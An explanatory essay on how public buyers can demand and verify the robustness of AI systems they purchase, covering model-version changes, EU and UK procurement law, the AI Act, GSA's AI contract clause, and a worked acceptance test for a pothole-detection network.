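Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran two versions of the commercial product Transpara on the same 117,709 breast-screening examinations from Norway (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 indicating a high risk of cancer. For cancers the screening programme had found, the AUC rose from 0.949 with the older version to 0.976 with the newer one.

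| Type of cancer | Total | Score of 10, old version | Score of 10, new version | Gained a score of 10 | Lost a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 737 | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Found between screenings | 200 | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The update is clearly better for the cancers in the first row. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the total hardly changed, but nearly a quarter of the women got a different result. Human readers had missed these cancers or could not yet see them, so a hospital might have bought the product mainly to find more of them. The new version also gave a score of 10 to about 600 more examinations without a cancer diagnosis.

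All the images came from one type of X-ray machine, so another hospital would have to repeat the comparison on images from its own machines. This takes little work if it has kept a labelled test set, because it only has to run the new version on the old images. For the pothole network, the city should ask for both error rates and then look at the individual photographs whose label changed. If the new version misses ten deep potholes that the old one found but detects twenty more shallow cracks, the average will have improved while the service has become worse. The test set also needs new photographs from time to time, or it will stop resembling what the lorries' cameras record.

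Essex may now need a repeat test too, because the force says its supplier has made improvements to reduce the differences between groups. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and the supplier reported no false matches among 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If the faces were independent, that would support a false alert rate below about 1 in 118,000. The result doesn't show whether the system still misses half the people on the watchlist. If the force has installed a new version, it would have to send actors past the vans again to find out.

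## What can a public buyer demand in the tender and the contract?

A buyer that wants to retest a system after an update has to know that the update happened. It may also need the new file's hash, a way to send test photographs to the service and a supplier willing to fix any problems the test finds. Suppliers have much more reason to agree to all this while they are competing for the contract than afterwards.

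### Proof that a buyer can require from bidders

Article 44 of *Directive 2014/24/EU*, the EU's main law on public purchasing, lets a buyer require a test report or certificate as proof that a product meets the tender's requirements. The report or certificate must come from an accredited conformity assessment body. If the buyer names a particular body, it must also accept certificates from equivalent bodies.

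For robustness, the exception in the same article matters more. If a bidder can't get the required document, or can't get it in time, through no fault of its own, the buyer has to accept other suitable proof, such as a technical dossier from the manufacturer. Hardly any laboratory is accredited to test the robustness of a pothole network, so most bidders could use this exception. The city should expect dossiers and list in the tender what they have to contain, such as the error rate in each condition and the version tested.

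A bidder that uses the exception must still prove with its dossier that its product meets the requirement. If the tender requires 90% accuracy in rain, the bidder can't submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, because it contains no accuracy figure. The city can also check the claims itself by testing every bidder's product on its secret photographs. Article 67 of the directive is a good legal basis for this, because it requires buyers to verify bidders' information and proof when in doubt.

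The city also has to decide whether robustness is a minimum requirement or only earns points. Suppose price counts for 70 points, accuracy in rain for 10 and everything else for 20. Supplier B bids €800,000 and gets all 70 points for price. Supplier A bids €1,000,000 and gets 70 × 0.8 = 56. Even if A gets all 10 points for rain and B gets none, B wins by four points if they tie on everything else. Yet B's network makes about three times as many errors in rain as A's. A minimum of 90% accuracy in rain would exclude B regardless of its price.

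On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this directive and two others with a regulation, the Public Procurement Act. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Public Procurement Act*). In late November the European Parliament's committee had still not appointed the member who will lead its work on the proposal (Legal 500, *Public Procurement Act*, 2026). A city that issues a tender in 2027 should therefore plan on Article 44, as its national law implements it.

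Under the proposal, quality would normally count for at least 30% of the award. Mondaq's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* predicts that this will make bidders' evidence for their technical claims more important. But quality already counts for 30% in the example above, and B still wins. Buyers could also still award a contract on price alone if the specifications or contract conditions ensure sufficient quality, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Either way, buyers would rely mainly on the minimum requirement to secure robustness.

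Procurement Pathway's *Reg. 44 (PCR 2015)* summarises the rule in the UK's 2015 regulations, which was almost the same as Article 44. The Procurement Act 2023 replaced those regulations in February 2025 for most buyers outside Scotland. Under section 56, a buyer must describe what it needs by performance or function, not by design, where appropriate. "Finds 95% of deep potholes" fits this better than "uses adversarial training". If the tender refers to a UK standard, the buyer must accept an equivalent one, but it can ask for certification or other evidence.

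For contracts worth more than £5 million, British buyers normally must also publish at least three key performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. A British city could use the share of deep potholes that the network misses as one of these indicators, and would then have to keep measuring it after the purchase.

### What the AI Act provides without a contract

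Suppose a city buys a network that helps decide who receives housing benefit, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The instructions for use must include the tested level of robustness and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, they might include an accuracy figure of 94% and a warning that accuracy is lower on handwritten forms. The city can then compare its own results with that figure. However, the Act only requires the instructions to accompany the system, so the tender should ask for them with the bid. Otherwise, they could arrive after the city has signed.

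The more detailed evidence is in the provider's technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the Act, this includes the metrics for robustness, the main characteristics of the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider has to keep the documentation available for the national authorities, and a notified body sees it if one is involved. Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, have no right to see it, even if they are public bodies. If the city wants the signed test reports, it has to ask for them in the contract.

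Deployers of high-risk systems also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. As far as they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.

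A bad contract can make these duties hard to perform. The city can't monitor much if the supplier keeps the logs, and it will hesitate to suspend a service if it has to keep paying for it. None of these rights and duties apply to a pothole network that isn't high-risk, so the contract has to supply them all.

### Ready-made clauses leave the numbers blank

Buyers can base such a contract on the EU model contractual clauses for AI. A group of public procurement specialists published an updated set in 2025, with the European Commission's support. The clauses are voluntary, and they come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

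The full version closes the gap in documentation by requiring the supplier to deliver the technical documentation as well as the instructions with the system. The supplier also has to update both after a substantial modification, and the buyer gets a right to audit. But on robustness, the clauses repeat the Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level and leave the details to an annex. If the annex is vague, the city has nothing more specific than the Act's requirement. The clauses also don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, so the city has to write the acceptance test and its consequences into the rest of the contract.

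In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 (2025) to make sure their contracts allow continued testing and monitoring of AI systems. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, has since written testing rights into a standard clause. It released drafts in March and June 2026, issued the final text on 28 September and put the clause into effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the clause as a deviation from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking and another round of public comments to follow.

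The clause allows the government to run automated assessments of a large language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", as Will reports. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. Robustness could be one of those factors, but an agency that wants a particular level of robustness still has to specify it in its own order.

The contractor must report within seven calendar days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or degrades performance or truthfulness. This leaves the contractor to judge whether a change is for the worse before reporting it. It could reasonably decide not to report an update that corrects more errors than it introduces, even though earlier test results no longer describe the updated system. For robustness, a duty to report every change to the weights, preprocessing or settings would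 be safer.

The contractor may not know about a change to the model either. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors remain responsible even for models they don't control, and may depend on the developer for information. A city that buys a letter-sorting tool built on someone else's model should ask to see where the supplier's contract with the developer requires the developer to report changes.

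GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of the product and receives or produces government data, so a federal road agency buying a network to sort photographs would have to write its own terms.

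### Turning "shall be robust" into a test

Suppose the city's first draft requires that "the system shall be robust to local weather conditions". Even supplier B could sign that in good faith. The city's lawyers would then have to argue about what "robust" means after the potholes had gone unrepaired. A usable requirement might look like this:

| Element | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Property | A failure is a "no defect" label on a photograph of a pothole deeper than 40 mm and wider than 150 mm, as measured on the street by an inspector |
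| Conditions | Dry asphalt by day, wet asphalt at dusk and wet cobblestones by day, with the cameras in the lorries and one photograph per pothole |
| Threshold | A failure rate below 5% in each condition |
| Sample size | 311 photographs per condition, which the supplier has not seen; at most 8 failures in each |
| False alarms | At most 40 "defect" labels on 2,000 photographs of sound road |
| Version | The system as installed in the lorries, with hashes of the model file, the preprocessing program and the settings; 30 days' notice of any change, and a new test at the supplier's expense |
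| Remedy | A second attempt within 60 days, with new photographs; if that fails too, the city can refuse delivery and pay nothing |

The limit of 8 failures allows for the second attempt. If a system's true failure rate in one condition is 5%, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing there on each attempt, or just under 5% over both. With a limit of 9, the chance over both attempts would be nearly 10%. Testing three conditions requires no further correction, because the system has to pass all of them.

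Good systems can also fail the test. One that misses 2% of deep potholes in every condition has a 56% chance of passing on the first attempt and an 81% chance of passing within two attempts. The city should tell bidders this, because they will either aim for a lower failure rate or charge for the risk.

Without the row on false alarms, a system that labelled every photograph "defect" would pass. Even with that row, if one photograph in 50 shows a pothole and the system only just meets the limit, repair crews would find nothing on about half their visits. If the city can't accept that, it has to set a lower limit, which may mean missing more potholes.

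Each attempt needs 933 photographs of measured potholes. The city can send lorries past potholes already on the repair list, but a small town may not have 311 potholes in cobblestones. It could relax the threshold for that surface. For example, a single test with 76 photographs and at most 3 failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 10%.

Once the system is in service, the city shouldn't terminate the contract over a single failed check. If the city repeats the test every three months in just one condition, a system that misses 2% of potholes has a 54% chance of failing at least once in a year. It would be fairer to follow a failed check with a larger one. If the supplier fails that as well, the city could reduce the fee and require a return to the previous version.

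The contract also needs a procedure for disputed labels. It could let the supplier see the failures and challenge individual labels, but not get the labelling rule changed after the results are known.

A requirement for a mathematical proof must be just as precise. The city could require, for example, that at least 450 of 500 photographs it chooses keep a correct label under every change of up to one step out of 255 in each colour value. The supplier would also have to hand over the files needed to rerun the proofs and allow a margin for rounding on the lorry's computer. For the pothole detector, such a proof is probably not worth the money, because the acceptance test measures what the city cares about and a requirement that few bidders can meet usually raises the price.

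### What buyers ask for in practice

A requirement like this only helps if it is in the tender. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that purchasing practices shaped by decades-old laws and norms largely determine which AI the cities buy and who has a say in it. Some AI tools never go through a competitive tender, so the clauses a city writes for tenders don't apply to them. A city could require a short test of every AI tool before staff use it on real cases, whatever the tool's price.

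In Britain, a 2026 workshop held by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, found that buyers rarely ask for model documentation. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single event run by a suppliers' organisation. It still counts against the idea that trade secrets are the main obstacle to obtaining documentation, because suppliers rarely receive a request they could refuse. It also means that good documentation does little to help a supplier win contracts.

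Lack of expertise is part of the explanation, but many useful checks require very little expertise. Anyone who compared the product names could have found that Essex Police had taken its planned threshold from a test of another company's product. The city needs a statistician to set the sample size and the number of failures allowed, but perhaps only for a few days.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

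GSA's negotiations with industry give some idea of which demands suppliers resist. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The June draft pulled back from this and exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The final clause strengthened the protection of contractors' existing intellectual property but kept the right to test.

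A buyer may therefore get further by asking to test a system than by asking for documents about it. The argument for testing also applies to a city, even though a city has far less bargaining power than GSA. The acceptance test above requires only inputs and outputs, so a supplier who refuses it on grounds of trade secrecy is in effect asking the city to buy the system without testing it.

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to handing over weights. One answer is supervised access: a laboratory's engineers run attacks or a verifier on the supplier's premises and take away only the results and a hash of the weights file. The supplier could prepare a different network for the visit, so the city still has to compare that hash with the hash of the file installed in the lorries. The contract should also state what the laboratory can tell the city, because supervised access is of little use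 if the supplier can veto the report.

Another answer is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the weights, the preprocessing program and the test records. The contract lists the events that allow their release, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a dispute over a failed test. The escrow agent should run the deposited system when it arrives and after each update, because a deposit with a missing software library may be useless years later. Escrow preserves a reference copy that the supplier can't quietly change, though it doesn't prove that the system is robust. Neither arrangement works if the supplier uses another company's model and doesn't have the weights. The city then has to rely on query tests, unless the model's developer agrees to cooperate.

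Suppliers also object that wider access creates security risks. Access to the weights does make attacks much easier, which is a good reason to give the weights to one laboratory rather than to every department that uses the system. But this risk doesn't justify withholding the measured error rates. If an attack test finds a serious weakness, the city and the supplier can agree to keep the successful examples secret until the supplier has fixed it.

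The strongest objection to requiring independent tests is their cost, especially for small firms. If a test costs €15,000 and twenty cities each demand their own, a small supplier would have to spend €300,000 before earning anything, while a large one could spread the same cost over many more contracts. Article 44 gives some protection by letting a bidder that cannot obtain a certificate in time offer a dossier instead. The city can also pay for the acceptance test and run it only on the two or three best bids.

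Sharing a test would help both buyers and suppliers. If a full test with thousands of labelled photographs costs €60,000, it would take 40% of a €150,000 contract. Twenty cities could instead pay €3,000 each for a shared test and €6,000 each for a small test on their own streets, a total of 6% of each contract. The supplier would take the full test once per version instead of twenty times.

Somebody has to run the shared test and keep its photographs secret and up to date. A mistake in the test would affect twenty cities at once. If the shared collection has no photographs of wet cobblestones, for example, every city could buy a network that fails on them, so the €6,000 for local photographs is the part of the budget to protect.
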